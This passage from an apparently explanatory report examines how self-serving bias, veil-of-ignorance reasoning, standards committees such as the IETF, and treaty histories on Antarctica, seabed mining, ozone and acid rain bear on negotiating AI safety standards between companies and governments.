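The average number of rounds counts a failed negotiation as seven rounds. The difference in settlement rates is large, but it comes from nine failures in one group and one in the other. The gap in predictions among those who made lists is also imprecise, with a standard error of $6,091, so the true gap could plausibly be zero or more than $15,000.

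Across all 49 pairs, the motorcyclist's prediction exceeded the driver's by an average of 6,562 dollars when they settled and 41,800 dollars when they didn't. The larger gap could block a deal, depending on the fees still to be paid. Suppose the motorcyclist expects the judge to award 50,000 dollars and the driver expects 8,200. In the first round, each would still have to pay 25,000 dollars in fees to reach the judge. The motorcyclist expects to net 25,000 dollars and the driver expects to lose 33,200, so both prefer any settlement between those amounts.

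If their offers don't overlap in that round, each pays 5,000 dollars and has only 20,000 dollars of fees left to avoid. The motorcyclist now wants at least 30,000 dollars, but the driver will pay at most 28,200. They no longer have a zone of agreement, unless one of them dislikes risk or changes his prediction. A pair whose predictions differed by 6,562 dollars would still have had one in the fifth round.

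Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, traces this condition to a model by the economist Steven Shavell, in which a case goes to trial if the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to lose by at least the sum of their legal costs. Settling can't save legal costs the parties have already spent. AI companies could face the same problem with technical standards. Agreeing on a common system for testing models saves each company the cost of building its own, so companies have less to gain from agreeing once each has built one.

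In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, just warning people about the bias changed neither its size nor the settlement rate. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues think the lists worked because people otherwise ignore or discount evidence against their own side. Opponents didn't see the lists, so participants could admit a weakness without revealing it to the other side.

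*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes from this research that reducing the bias can reduce impasse. Landeo's review is less hopeful and says the bias generally persists despite such interventions and experience. The student experiments are consistent with both views, since the list worked but the warning did not.

A negotiator may also benefit from staying biased. Landeo describes a model by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino in which the bias works as a commitment for whoever receives a settlement offer. Someone who sincerely expects to win in court will reject a low offer, so his opponent has to offer more or risk a trial. A company that listed the weaknesses in its own position might therefore settle for less if its competitor didn't do the same. A mediator could ask both to list their weaknesses at the same time, as the experimenters did.

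The bias can also affect safety before any dispute begins. In a model by Landeo and two co-authors, companies that are too optimistic about winning in court spend less on preventing accidents, which makes accidents more likely. Liability rules might therefore affect AI developers less than lawmakers intended.

### Fairer choices and more agreement

These experiments test whether opponents agree, while others test whether individuals choose more fairly when they don't know, or imagine not knowing, whom their choice will favour. According to McAdams (1998), a review of experiments in law and economics, psychologists typically ask people questions and pay everyone the same, while economists make pay depend on people's decisions. The two methods often give different results, so people who give fairer answers in a survey may not be more flexible when they negotiate.

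*Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2011) surveyed university students in the United States and China about how to share the cost of slowing climate change. Each group tended to favour a division that suited its own country. When the survey disguised the countries, the two groups disagreed less. However, the students gave opinions and didn't have to reach a deal. Real climate negotiators also know which country they work for, and hiding this from them would require hiding much of the problem too.

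Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) reported seven experiments with 6,261 participants in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. Some participants first considered what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be, then faced an ordinary version of the same dilemma. They chose the greatest total benefit more often than other participants did, including in a medical dilemma, a question about self-driving cars and a real donation to one of two charities. Further tests suggested that impartial thinking caused the difference, rather than practice with probabilities or simply taking another person's perspective.

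In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) instead kept some participants from knowing their actual position in a group. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose whether an AI assistant should produce the most for the group as a whole or give priority to helping the worst-off. Participants who didn't know their position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did, and were more likely to explain their choice in terms of fairness. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained the difference.

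They were also more likely to keep to their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and some could gain by switching. This is some evidence that a rule can survive once people know whom it favours, a point on which the theory of early agreements is weak. But these participants only had to stand by a choice they had made alone, with little money at stake, whereas a company that broke a safety agreement might gain billions.

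Huang and colleagues' participants shifted towards options with the greatest total benefit, while Weidinger and colleagues' shifted towards helping the worst-off. The tasks were very different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that impartial people can still disagree. Suppose one testing rule would give a large developer 10 and a small one 1, and another would give them 5 and 4. Two negotiators who don't favour their own sides might still fail to agree, because one who wants the greatest total prefers the first rule, which produces 11 instead of 9, and one who gives priority to the worse-off firm prefers the second.

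Opponents can also agree on unfair terms. The students who listed the weaknesses in their own case settled more often, but a settlement rate shows only that both sides accepted the terms. Nobody outside the pair had anything at stake in the lawsuit. Two AI developers, by contrast, might find it easy to agree on a weak testing rule because the people it fails to protect have no part in the negotiation.

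These experiments compare people who know their position with people who don't, or with people who imagine that they don't. None gives participants partial knowledge, such as a 70 per cent chance of being the motorcyclist. It would be easy to change the lawsuit experiment to test this. If the bias grew in proportion to how far the odds were from even, a pair who both knew that one of them had a 70 per cent chance of being the motorcyclist would show about 40 per cent of the full bias. The gap of 21,783 dollars in the MBA experiment would shrink to about 8,700, which would leave room for a deal until the fifth round. But if people started to think like the motorcyclist as soon as they thought they were likely to be him, almost the whole gap would remain, and the room for a deal would disappear after the third round.

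That difference matters a great deal for AI rules because the parties usually know their own stakes only in part. Under the first assumption, negotiating while the odds are close to even would avoid most of the bias. Under the second, a company with slightly more computing power than its competitors might already be interpreting the evidence as a future leader would.

### From students to companies and states

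Laboratory experiments are good at testing whether one thing causes another, because researchers can assign people to groups at random. The usual worry, McAdams explains, is whether the results apply outside the laboratory. In the 1995 experiment, the driver had $10 at stake, and going to the judge cost each side $2.50. The participants had half an hour, no boss or voters to answer to, and no reason to care about setting a precedent.

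Students also differ from other people in how they treat risk. McAdams cites an experiment in which students were more risk-averse than prisoners. This could matter for AI bargaining, where risk aversion can help or hinder a deal.

There is little sign that professionals are less biased than students. Stark and Milyavsky report that, in earlier studies, lawyers and law students tended to be overconfident and make self-serving judgments of fairness when they represented a client, so representing someone else is evidently not enough to make a person neutral. Their own study assigned 468 law students from 12 American law schools to a side in a simulated injury case, to test whether people who strongly prefer clear answers are more prone to these biases.

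In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), 481 American lawyers named the minimum they hoped to achieve in a real case heading for trial and estimated their chance of achieving it. They were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years in practice were no better at estimating. Asking some of them to give reasons why they might fall short didn't make their estimates more accurate.

That last result casts doubt on whether listing weaknesses would help in real negotiations. But the MBA experiment compared the two sides' predictions with each other, while the study of lawyers compared predictions with outcomes. Lawyers preparing for trial have also presumably thought about the weaknesses in their cases already, so they may learn little from listing them. The same would be true of an AI company whose lawyers had spent a year on a draft rule.

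Experience could reduce the bias, but Babcock and colleagues doubt that it often does. A negotiator would have to lose repeatedly by more than he expected, and then blame his own judgment rather than an unfair judge. AI companies have had few chances to learn this way, because each major rule is new and the people who negotiated the last one may have left.

More preparation may even make agreement harder. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) ran two experiments in which negotiators who failed to settle suffered a strike that cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased, and giving them background information increased the bias. People with more information have more to choose from when they look for support for their position. A government with a large technical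 staff may therefore enter negotiations with better information and a more one-sided view.

Some evidence also comes from real negotiations. Babcock and Loewenstein review a study that asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts they considered comparable to their own. The answers showed a self-serving bias, which was related to impasse. These were experienced negotiators with real salaries at stake. But the study was not an experiment, so some other difference between districts might explain the strikes. Autor also warns that the answers may have been strategic. A union president may name well-paid districts because it helps his case, whether or not he believes they are comparable.

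Even if the bias is as strong among professionals, delaying when people learn their roles is hard outside the laboratory. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that people in a real collision know from the start whether they were on the motorcycle or in the car. Similarly, a company knows whether it publishes its model weights, and a state knows whether it has a frontier developer.

The lawsuit also differed from most AI negotiations because a judge had already decided the case. Both sides were guessing at the same number, and they knew the judge's decision would apply if they failed to settle. When talks on an AI standard fail, the parties may face a new law, a race or several more years of talks. They can therefore disagree because of biased predictions about which will happen, as well as biased judgments of what is fair.

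Negotiators can still sometimes make a decision before they know whom it will help. Suppose two developers want a common test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons. They could agree on the questions and the passing score before either has tested its next model. Unlike in the 1995 experiment, each may have a rough idea of how its model will do. But neither can choose the passing score to fit a result it has already seen.

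## Records of technical standards committees

Engineers on technical standards committees regularly choose between designs that will favour one company over another, and some committees keep detailed public records. A committee discusses proposals until it reaches consensus, and companies then decide for themselves whether to adopt the result. Yates and Murphy trace this method to engineering societies at the end of the nineteenth century.

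Consensus usually means more than a majority but less than unanimity. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009; journal version 2012) quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition, which requires the absence of "sustained opposition" by any important interest. A determined company can therefore delay a standard for years, even without a formal veto.

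Most of the standards in this research concern compatibility, such as whether one company's phone works on another's network. Nearly every company prefers some common standard to none, but each may want its own design chosen, especially once it has patents or products. Suppose two companies propose equally good designs, and a common standard is worth 20 to them in total. Without patents, each gets 10 whichever design wins. If each then patents its design and can charge the other a royalty of 2, the winner gets 12 and the loser 8. With a royalty of 5, the winner gets 15 and the loser 5. A company with a product ready to ship also gains a head start if its design wins, while the loser has to redesign.

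Standards bodies discourage companies from paying each other to agree. Consumers seldom take part in the negotiations, so such payments could break competition law. The payments might also tempt companies to submit weak proposals just to be paid to withdraw them.

*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares committees with markets in which companies choose without negotiating. As Farrell and Simcoe summarize the results, a committee is more likely to get everyone onto the same standard, but it is slow. Two evenly matched sides would do better to toss a coin at the start. Companies in the model know everything about each other's proposals, so they learn nothing from the delay.

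### Delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The best measurements of such delay come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; journal version 2012) uses the IETF's public archives to test whether commercial interest slowed its work. The IETF began in 1986 with mostly academic and government researchers, and commercial use of the internet was restricted until 1991. The share of participants who were company employees then rose from about half in 1993 to over 80 per cent in 2001. A committee on instant messaging received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL while the two companies were competing for that market.

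Anyone can submit a draft to an IETF committee. Members discuss it by email and at three meetings a year, and the committee's chair decides whether they have reached "rough consensus", which means support from well over 51 per cent of active participants. A steering group then reviews the draft. Not all published documents set standards; some go through the same process but only give information or describe experiments, and nobody has to comply with them.

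Simcoe studied 2,601 drafts that 249 committees received between 1993 and 2003. Standards took an average of 774 days, and the other documents took 595. He measured commercial interest by the percentage of email domains on a committee's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Simcoe compared the time taken to produce standards with the time taken to produce documents that set no standard, and looked at how the gap changed as commercial participation rose. This helps separate commercial conflict from other causes of delay, because difficult technology or a slow chair should delay both kinds of document, while companies have little reason to fight over one that sets no standard. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation widened the gap by 7.8 days. Participation grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly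 eight months, although with sampling error the figure could be anywhere from about four to eleven months.

Part of that gap comes from the comparison documents, which got faster by 3.3 days per point, while standards slowed by about 4.5 days. If something unrelated to conflict sped up only the comparison documents, the delay was probably closer to four and a half months. Simcoe's estimate from standards alone is similar, at 4.2 days per point.

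Committees may also have turned controversial standards into informational documents, which would hide some of the conflict. To check this, Simcoe used words such as "MUST" in the first draft as a sign that its authors meant to set a standard. The estimate then rose to 12.3 days per point, though with a much larger margin of error. All these estimates show commercial interest slowing agreement, so that finding is more secure than the exact length of the delay.

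The effect was largest for applications and the protocols just beneath them, where companies were still inventing products. Simcoe found less conflict over the internet's basic protocols, many of which engineers had settled before most companies arrived. This fits the argument for agreeing early, although slower innovation in the basic protocols would also have left less to fight about.

Drafts with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than others, again measured against documents that set no standard. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade. A company can give way on one standard in return for help with another, or offer a patent licence, but a university researcher usually works on only one or two standards. When he compares drafts within the same committee, the difference shrinks to about three months and is no longer statistically significant.

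Simcoe's ratio can't separate the effect of how much companies had at stake from the effect of how well they knew their stakes. As a technology approaches the market, companies have more to lose and know better which design would suit them. His results therefore support starting negotiations early, but they don't show that uncertainty itself makes agreement easier.

### A coin, a chair or a contest

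Delay can also do some good. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, two companies each know the quality of their own proposal but not the other's, and neither can compromise or pay the other to give in. This leads to a war of attrition, as in Fearon's model of two governments.

A company with a good proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer, and the better proposal wins. The more the winner gets compared with the loser, the longer this takes. If a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the royalty is 5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, a company with a proposal of quality 30 concedes after nearly two years, and one with a proposal of quality 60 concedes after almost nine. With a royalty of 2, the first concedes after about six months and the second after just over two years.

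The companies could toss a coin at the start instead. Or a neutral chair who knows nothing about the quality of either proposal could break the deadlock at random after a while, by which time the weakest proposals will have dropped out. The table gives the average quality of the chosen design, discounted for delay. Picking the better design with no delay would score 67.

| Royalty | Winner and loser get | Hold out to the end | Coin toss at the start | Neutral chair | Chair steps in after |
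|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 and 8 | 59 | 50 | 60 | 17 months |
| 3.3 | 13.3 and 6.7 | 53 | 50 | 57 | 14 months |
| 5 | 15 and 5 | 46 | 50 | 55 | 10 months |

Holding out works well when the winner's advantage is small. It can also be best when an occasional proposal is far better than the rest, because then it is worth waiting to find out which one. An immediate coin toss is better than holding out to the end when the proposals are probably similar and the winner gets much more than the loser (in this example, at least about 2.4 times as much). The chair does best in every row, and should step in sooner when more is at stake.

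In the model, a coin toss encourages companies to work on their proposals because it avoids a long contest, which would delay the reward for a good design. But Farrell and Simcoe warn that a formal coin-toss rule could attract weak proposals from companies hoping to get lucky.

They also find that companies would often prefer a chair who breaks deadlocks if they had to choose before knowing how good their proposals were. Once they know, companies with strong proposals want the contest to run longer, so such a chair is unlikely to get everyone's support. A committee that wants a tie-breaker should therefore appoint one before its members learn how good their proposals are.

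Meeting more often would probably help less, because in the model the companies already meet continuously and the delay comes from each waiting for the other to give in. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets electrical standards, reported in 1994 that it had cut the time for approval and publication by 60 per cent. But the earlier stages, in which members work out the standard's content, took about as long as before.

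### Settling terms early

A committee can also decide before its members have patents or products to defend. This reduces conflict, but members know less about what the technology will need to do, so Farrell and Simcoe compare very early decisions to a random choice. Early internet engineers, for example, gave each address 32 bits, which turned out to be too few. Deciding early is best when needs are fairly predictable and companies are about to invest heavily in rival designs.

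Starting several standards efforts at once keeps more options open, but each may gain supporters who later refuse to give way. A committee of the engineering association IEEE spent three years on a standard for ultra-wideband wireless networks, then disbanded because two rival groups of companies could not compromise.

Many standards bodies try to limit their members' stakes. They ask members to disclose relevant patents before the committee chooses a design, and to license essential ones on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Otherwise a company could stay silent until other companies had built products around its patent, then demand a high royalty. A few bodies, including IEEE, have also encouraged companies to state in advance the most they would charge.

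In the example, a rule that cut the royalty from 5 to 2 would raise the score for holding out from 46 to 59. The better design would still win, but sooner. A company could also offer a lower royalty in return for support, which would work much like a side payment.

This case for disclosure rules is theoretical, and the evidence Farrell and Simcoe mention mostly concerns companies accused of getting around them. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against the computer maker Dell, which agreed to license its patents without charge. The commission also ruled that Rambus, which held memory-chip patents, had fraudulently exploited the standards process. It capped Rambus's royalties, but an appeals court sent the case back. These cases show that disclosure rules need enforcement, but not whether the rules make committees faster.

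Simcoe's data give some reason to expect only a modest gain. IETF standards took longer in committees whose members held more relevant patents. But when he compared standards with documents that set no standard, the extra delay was small and could have been due to chance. His patent measure was noisy because it counted companies' whole portfolios, not just the few patents that mattered for a particular standard. Even so, the evidence that patents caused the delay is weaker than the evidence that commercial interest in general did.

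Committees sometimes avoid choosing between competing designs. One group deadlocked over a modem standard included both designs in it. This can be a useful first step, because engineers can often build converters between the options, but it also means that two products can meet the same standard and still not work together.

### States with standards of their own

Governments have a similar problem when each already has a domestic standard. Urpelainen (2009) argues in *All or Nothing* that each government wants the others to adopt its standard, which would spare its companies the cost of changing and give them an advantage abroad. The governments may fight over whose standard to use, perhaps with trade threats, or agree on a blend that works worse than any of the originals.

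He explains this by increasing returns, meaning that each further part of a standard a state wins is worth more to it than the last. In his example, a state values getting its whole standard at 1 and getting half of it at only 1/4. An even chance of getting everything is worth 1/2, so both states would rather toss a coin than each take half. The great powers in Forethought's example preferred to split the world's resources, because they valued half nearly as much as the whole.

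If the two states are equally likely to win a fight over the standard, each will accept the blend only if fighting would cost it at least 1/4. A lottery would be better for both, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. Urpelainen thinks states use public arbitration partly to solve this problem. Neither state can be sure how the tribunal will rule, and the loser would damage its reputation by ignoring the decision. He cites a survey of 451 arbitrations between states from 1789 to 1990, of which 225 had a clear winner and only 30 could be classed as compromises with reasonable certainty. But many of the other results were unavailable or unclear, and states may choose arbitration mainly for disputes over things that are hard to divide.

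States can also prevent the problem by coordinating their rules while the rules are still new, which Urpelainen calls "preventive care". His main case is cooperation between the United States and Europe on chemical testing, which he studied through documents and dozens of interviews. The governments agreed to accept each other's test data, but not each other's procedures for companies to notify regulators about chemicals. Urpelainen attributes the difference to how entrenched incompatible domestic rules had already become.

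Many countries' rules for testing AI models are still new, so governments could try the same approach. They could, for example, agree on how to run and record a test before each builds a regulator around its own method. They would not have to agree yet on which results should keep a model off the market. Compatible rules would become harder to abandon as laboratories and companies came to rely on them.

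### What carries over to AI safety

Some AI standards resemble internet protocols. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) lists several candidates, including a common format for describing a model and a common way for users to report its flaws. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, already writes technical standards for certifying where media content came from. A developer gains little by using a format that nobody else can read, so the IETF's experience should apply fairly well to these standards.

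A developer may do better by staying outside a rule about how safe a model must be, whereas staying outside a compatibility standard would leave it with a product that didn't work with anyone else's. Suppose two developers each gain 10 from greater public trust if both follow a testing rule, and the tests cost each of them 6. Each then ends up with 4. If only one follows the rule, trust grows by half as much, so both gain 5. The developer that runs the tests loses 1 overall, while the other keeps the full 5, which is more than the 4 it would have had by joining.

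Good information about who will win can speed up agreement on a compatibility standard but block a safety standard. Simcoe expects companies to agree quickly on a compatibility standard if one of them clearly has better technology or more resources, because the others gain little by holding out. In the earlier two-firm example, however, B refused a safety rule once it was 90 per cent sure that A would lead.

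Holding out is also less likely to select the better proposal when the standard is a safety rule. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, both companies lose by waiting, so only one with a good proposal holds out for long. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that other things could affect patience, and that large firms may win because small ones need a standard more urgently. But a developer that is content without a safety rule loses nothing by waiting, so the company that holds out longest may be the one that wants the weakest rule.

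Companies can also move to another committee. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, grew frustrated with the IETF's slow pace and founded the World Wide Web Consortium with several browser developers. Mueller and Yoo argue that such competition keeps standards bodies responsive. But in an economic model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, companies choose the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. That could be dangerous with AI, because users may be satisfied with tests that do little to protect anyone else.

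Governments and large customers can put pressure on developers that reject a standard. Hospitals might buy only certified models. A law might set binding requirements and accept a committee's standard as one way to meet them, as the European Union's AI Act does. A developer could then no longer avoid all obligations by refusing to agree to the standard, so it would have more reason to argue about what the standard should require. The developer might still delay the committee to postpone the cost of complying, unless the government had set a date after which it would write the rule itself.

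## Treaty histories and the use of expiry and review clauses

Governments have often negotiated treaties without knowing exactly what they stood to gain or lose. The talks on Antarctica, seabed mining, the ozone layer and acid rain are useful examples because the parties learned more about their stakes over years of negotiation. In each case one can ask what the parties knew, demanded and finally accepted.

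### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but reserved the right to make their own. Every claimant knew which territory it could lose, but nobody knew whether it was worth anything, because nobody had found minerals there that a company could mine at a profit.

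The countries with territorial claims in Antarctica wanted to keep them, and the two superpowers wanted to be free to work anywhere on the continent. In 1959 twelve governments signed a treaty that left the dispute over those claims unresolved. While the treaty lasts, nothing a country does in Antarctica strengthens or weakens a claim, and no country may make a new one. The treaty also banned military bases and opened every research station to inspection, but it did not address mining.

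The Antarctic Treaty has no end date, but it has a review clause. From 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any government with a vote could call a conference to reconsider it. If the conference adopted an amendment and the voting members had not all ratified it within two years, any country could leave on two years' notice. A government that worried in 1959 about what it might be giving up therefore knew it could reopen the matter later.

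Rising oil prices in the 1970s increased interest in Antarctic minerals, and from 1982 to 1988 governments negotiated rules for mining them. Australia and France then refused to ratify the rules, mainly on environmental grounds. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead, and none of them called the review conference that year.

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty fits the argument that governments agree more easily before they know what they are dividing. But it is hard to tell whether their ignorance made the difference, because Antarctica also looked likely to stay worthless for decades. The governments may have signed because they had little to lose, regardless of whether they knew who would lose it.

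### The deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that the deep seabed held enormous mineral wealth and proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. He meant manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the Assembly endorsed his principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

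Detailed talks began in 1973, and by then the main parties knew their own interests. Companies from the United States, Japan, West Germany and a few other industrial countries were developing the equipment. Canada, Chile and Zambia mined some of the same metals on land and feared lower prices. Most developing countries had neither mines nor equipment, so they wanted an international authority to do the mining and share the proceeds. The United States wanted guaranteed access for its companies.

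The negotiators compromised by allowing both companies and the authority to mine. A company that wanted to mine would have to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The authority would choose one part for itself or for developing countries, and the company would get the other. Since the company couldn't know which part it would get, it had an incentive to divide the area fairly. The negotiators deliberately created this small uncertainty after the real uncertainty about who could mine had gone.

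The fees were harder to settle. India, speaking for many developing countries, proposed that a company pay 60 million dollars for each site before mining began, and the United States proposed no initial fee. Neither side knew much about the economics. Delegates then began to consult a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which showed that a fee of that size, due years before any revenue, would make mining almost impossible, but that companies could afford some initial fee. Both sides changed their positions. The delegates learned from the model how large the total gain might be, and because they already knew which side each country was on, this information helped them agree without creating new disputes.

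In 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. President Reagan objected to limits on production, to the compulsory sale of mining technology and to the review clause. Under that clause, a conference would reconsider the whole system fifteen years after commercial mining began. If the conference couldn't agree within five years, three-quarters of the members could change the rules for everyone. The United States could therefore have joined on terms it accepted and later been bound by terms it had rejected.

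Metal prices fell in the 1980s, and no company began commercial mining that decade. In 1994 governments removed the production limits, the compulsory sales and the review conference, and most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but didn't ratify it. The revision may have succeeded partly because the parties had learned that there was little money at stake for the time being.

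### The ozone layer

Companies used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health, but it disputed the evidence for more than a decade.

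When governments first discussed limits on CFCs in the mid-1980s, each side proposed measures it had already taken. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had restricted their use in spray cans, so they wanted everyone to do the same. The European Community had capped its production capacity, so it proposed a cap, which left its producers plenty of room to expand. Governments evidently knew their stakes well enough to choose rules that would mostly burden the other side.

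In September 1986 DuPont said it would support a worldwide limit on CFCs. It knew by then that the United States might restrict them on its own, which would have hurt American producers and spared European ones. It had also worked on substitutes, but these would cost several times as much as CFCs, so they wouldn't sell unless governments limited CFCs. DuPont could not know which substitutes would prove safe, or whether a competitor would get them to market first.

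Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. A limit could have raised rivals' costs, but CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company may simply have wanted one predictable global rule instead of several national ones. Its behaviour after the treaty suggests that the science also influenced its decision. Early in March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, shortly after an international panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated areas, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

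The American government had asked for an eventual cut in CFCs of up to 95 per cent, and the European Community had wanted little more than a freeze. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to halve consumption by the end of the century, with ten more years for developing countries. In 1990 governments agreed that industrial countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and they set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China and India had not yet joined the protocol. The fund started at 160 million dollars, with another 80 million to follow if both joined, which they soon did.

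The known winners and losers could still agree because the zone of agreement was very wide. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States, mostly from fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the costs. A party can accept quite a bad share of the gains when the total is that large.

### Acid rain

Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which the wind can carry hundreds of miles before it falls as acid rain. Norway and Sweden blamed much of the damage to their lakes on other countries' pollution. *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (Byrne, 2015) describes how polluting countries firmly opposed any target for cutting sulphur. European and North American governments therefore signed a convention in 1979 that had no numerical goals, timetable or means of enforcement. It mainly committed them to share information and measure pollution.

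West Germany was one of the opponents until 1982, when scientists reported widespread damage to its own forests. It then became one of the strongest supporters of cuts. Learning about its stake made West Germany more willing to agree because it found that it shared the problem.

By 1984 Sweden and several like-minded countries had promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, partly to embarrass those that wouldn't. A year later governments made this promise a binding protocol, with cuts measured from 1980 levels. Each member had to cut either its emissions or the amount that crossed its borders. The second option suited the Soviet Union because it could concentrate on its western regions. Byrne lists Britain, Poland, Spain, the United States and Yugoslavia among those that stayed out. British ministers said that the science was not settled and that Britain's emissions had already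 fallen considerably since 1970, a reduction the protocol did not count.

A flat 30 per cent cut was easy to understand but did not account for how much harm each country did or how much its cuts would cost. For the next protocol, negotiators used RAINS, a computer model from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War. The model estimated each country's emissions, where the wind would carry them and how much sulphur would land in each part of Europe. It compared that amount with the critical load, the most that local soil and water could take without significant harm. It could then calculate the cheapest combination of national cuts that would reach a chosen level of protection.

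Byrne notes that scientists and policymakers developed the models together, which gave the models considerable credibility, and that negotiators consulted two models besides RAINS. In 1994 governments agreed to close 60 per cent of the gap between actual pollution and critical loads. For an area that received 10 units of sulphur and could tolerate 5, the target would be 7. This was weaker than the most protective options, and governments cited costs as the reason.

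The national cuts were very unequal. Patt reports in *Transboundary air pollution* that Germany promised 87 per cent and Greece only 4 per cent, without compensation. So governments that knew far more about their stakes than in 1985 accepted a more uneven deal. But Germany had another reason to cut, because after reunification it was closing or refitting East Germany's dirtiest power stations anyway.

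Researchers also disagree about how much the early protocols achieved. According to Byrne, some scholars attribute the cuts after 1985 mainly to the decline of heavy industry and to unrelated energy policy. A later analysis, summarised by LSE, estimated what emissions would have been without the protocols of 1985, 1988 and 1991 and found that the protocols directly caused sizeable reductions.

### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

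Helm (1998), in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, used the 1985 sulphur protocol to examine what happens when countries are unsure about their own payoffs as well as each other's. Most models assume that governments start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned. Helm dropped this assumption because countries have different scientific traditions and cultures, and found that a government can then use uncertainty to hide its interest in who pays.

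Suppose one country is 50 per cent sure that sulphur is killing trees and would sign if it were 70 per cent sure. Another would refuse even if it were certain, because the wind carries its pollution abroad. Both can say that they are waiting for better science. Other governments can't easily tell them apart, so they don't know whether to fund more research, which might persuade the first, or to offer a side payment, which alone would persuade the second. Better evidence will eventually bring in the first country if its position is honest, but the second will have to find another reason to refuse.

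Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same article. In Helm's two-country example, uncertainty favours cooperation, as Young had predicted, although Kolstad finds the mechanism unclear. In his own model, he measures the difficulty of a deal by the side payment it needs. If two countries have equal costs but don't yet know their benefits, neither needs a payment. Once they know, one of them would lose from the deal without a payment about 71 per cent of the time.

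Kolstad also cites Richard Cooper, who drew the opposite conclusion from a century of agreements on public health. In 1851 twelve governments met in Paris to negotiate quarantine rules for ships, but they couldn't agree on how cholera spread. Britain had the largest merchant fleet and the most to lose from quarantine, and its experts tended to doubt that the disease was contagious. The first convention to take effect came in 1892, after Robert Koch had identified the cholera bacterium.

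In both the cholera talks and the acid rain talks, governments used doubts about the science to defend positions that also suited their interests, and most changed position when the evidence became clear. They were mainly unsure whether the problem was real and what would solve it, and a clear answer to that kind of question gives everyone a reason to act.

None of the four treaties is a good test of Buchanan's veil of uncertainty, because most of the parties knew which side they were on. Antarctic claimants knew their claims, mining countries knew they had the equipment, and Britain knew that the wind carried its pollution abroad. West Germany in 1979 came closest to not knowing its own position. It made a vague commitment that year and a firm one only after it had learned more. The histories are therefore better evidence about uncertainty over a rule's total effect than about uncertainty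 over who will gain.

Governments negotiating AI safety standards know some of their stakes and are unsure of others. A government may doubt whether advanced models could help terrorists make biological weapons, and better tests could change its mind, as forest surveys changed West Germany's. But if it also has an AI company that would pay most of the cost of a standard, other governments will find it hard to tell whether its call for more research is sincere or an excuse.

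### Counting clauses in signed treaties

Because it is easy to find an explanation that fits so few cases, researchers have also compared the terms of many treaties. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, a paper by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal in the political science journal *International Organization*, proposed that governments shape treaties to solve particular problems, such as cheating, disputes over who gets what, and uncertainty. It set out conjectures about which problem should lead to which treaty feature, and eight studies by other researchers tested them.

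One conjecture is that treaties become more flexible as uncertainty about their consequences grows. A flexible treaty may allow one member to depart from the rules temporarily, or all members to renegotiate them. The reasoning is that a government may refuse a fixed deal that could turn out badly, but accept the same deal if it can limit the damage later. Another conjecture is that flexibility also increases with disputes over members' shares, since a government can accept a poor share more easily if the share isn't permanent. A third is that flexibility decreases as the number of members rises, because renegotiation becomes harder.

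In a closing article, *Rational Design* (2001), the same three authors report that all five studies that tested the conjecture about uncertainty supported it. Three of the four studies that tested the conjecture about disputes over shares supported it. Only one study looked at the number of members. Two studies found that governments facing uncertainty kept more control. For example, when European countries set up a shared payments system after the Second World War, each kept a veto over the managing board's decisions.

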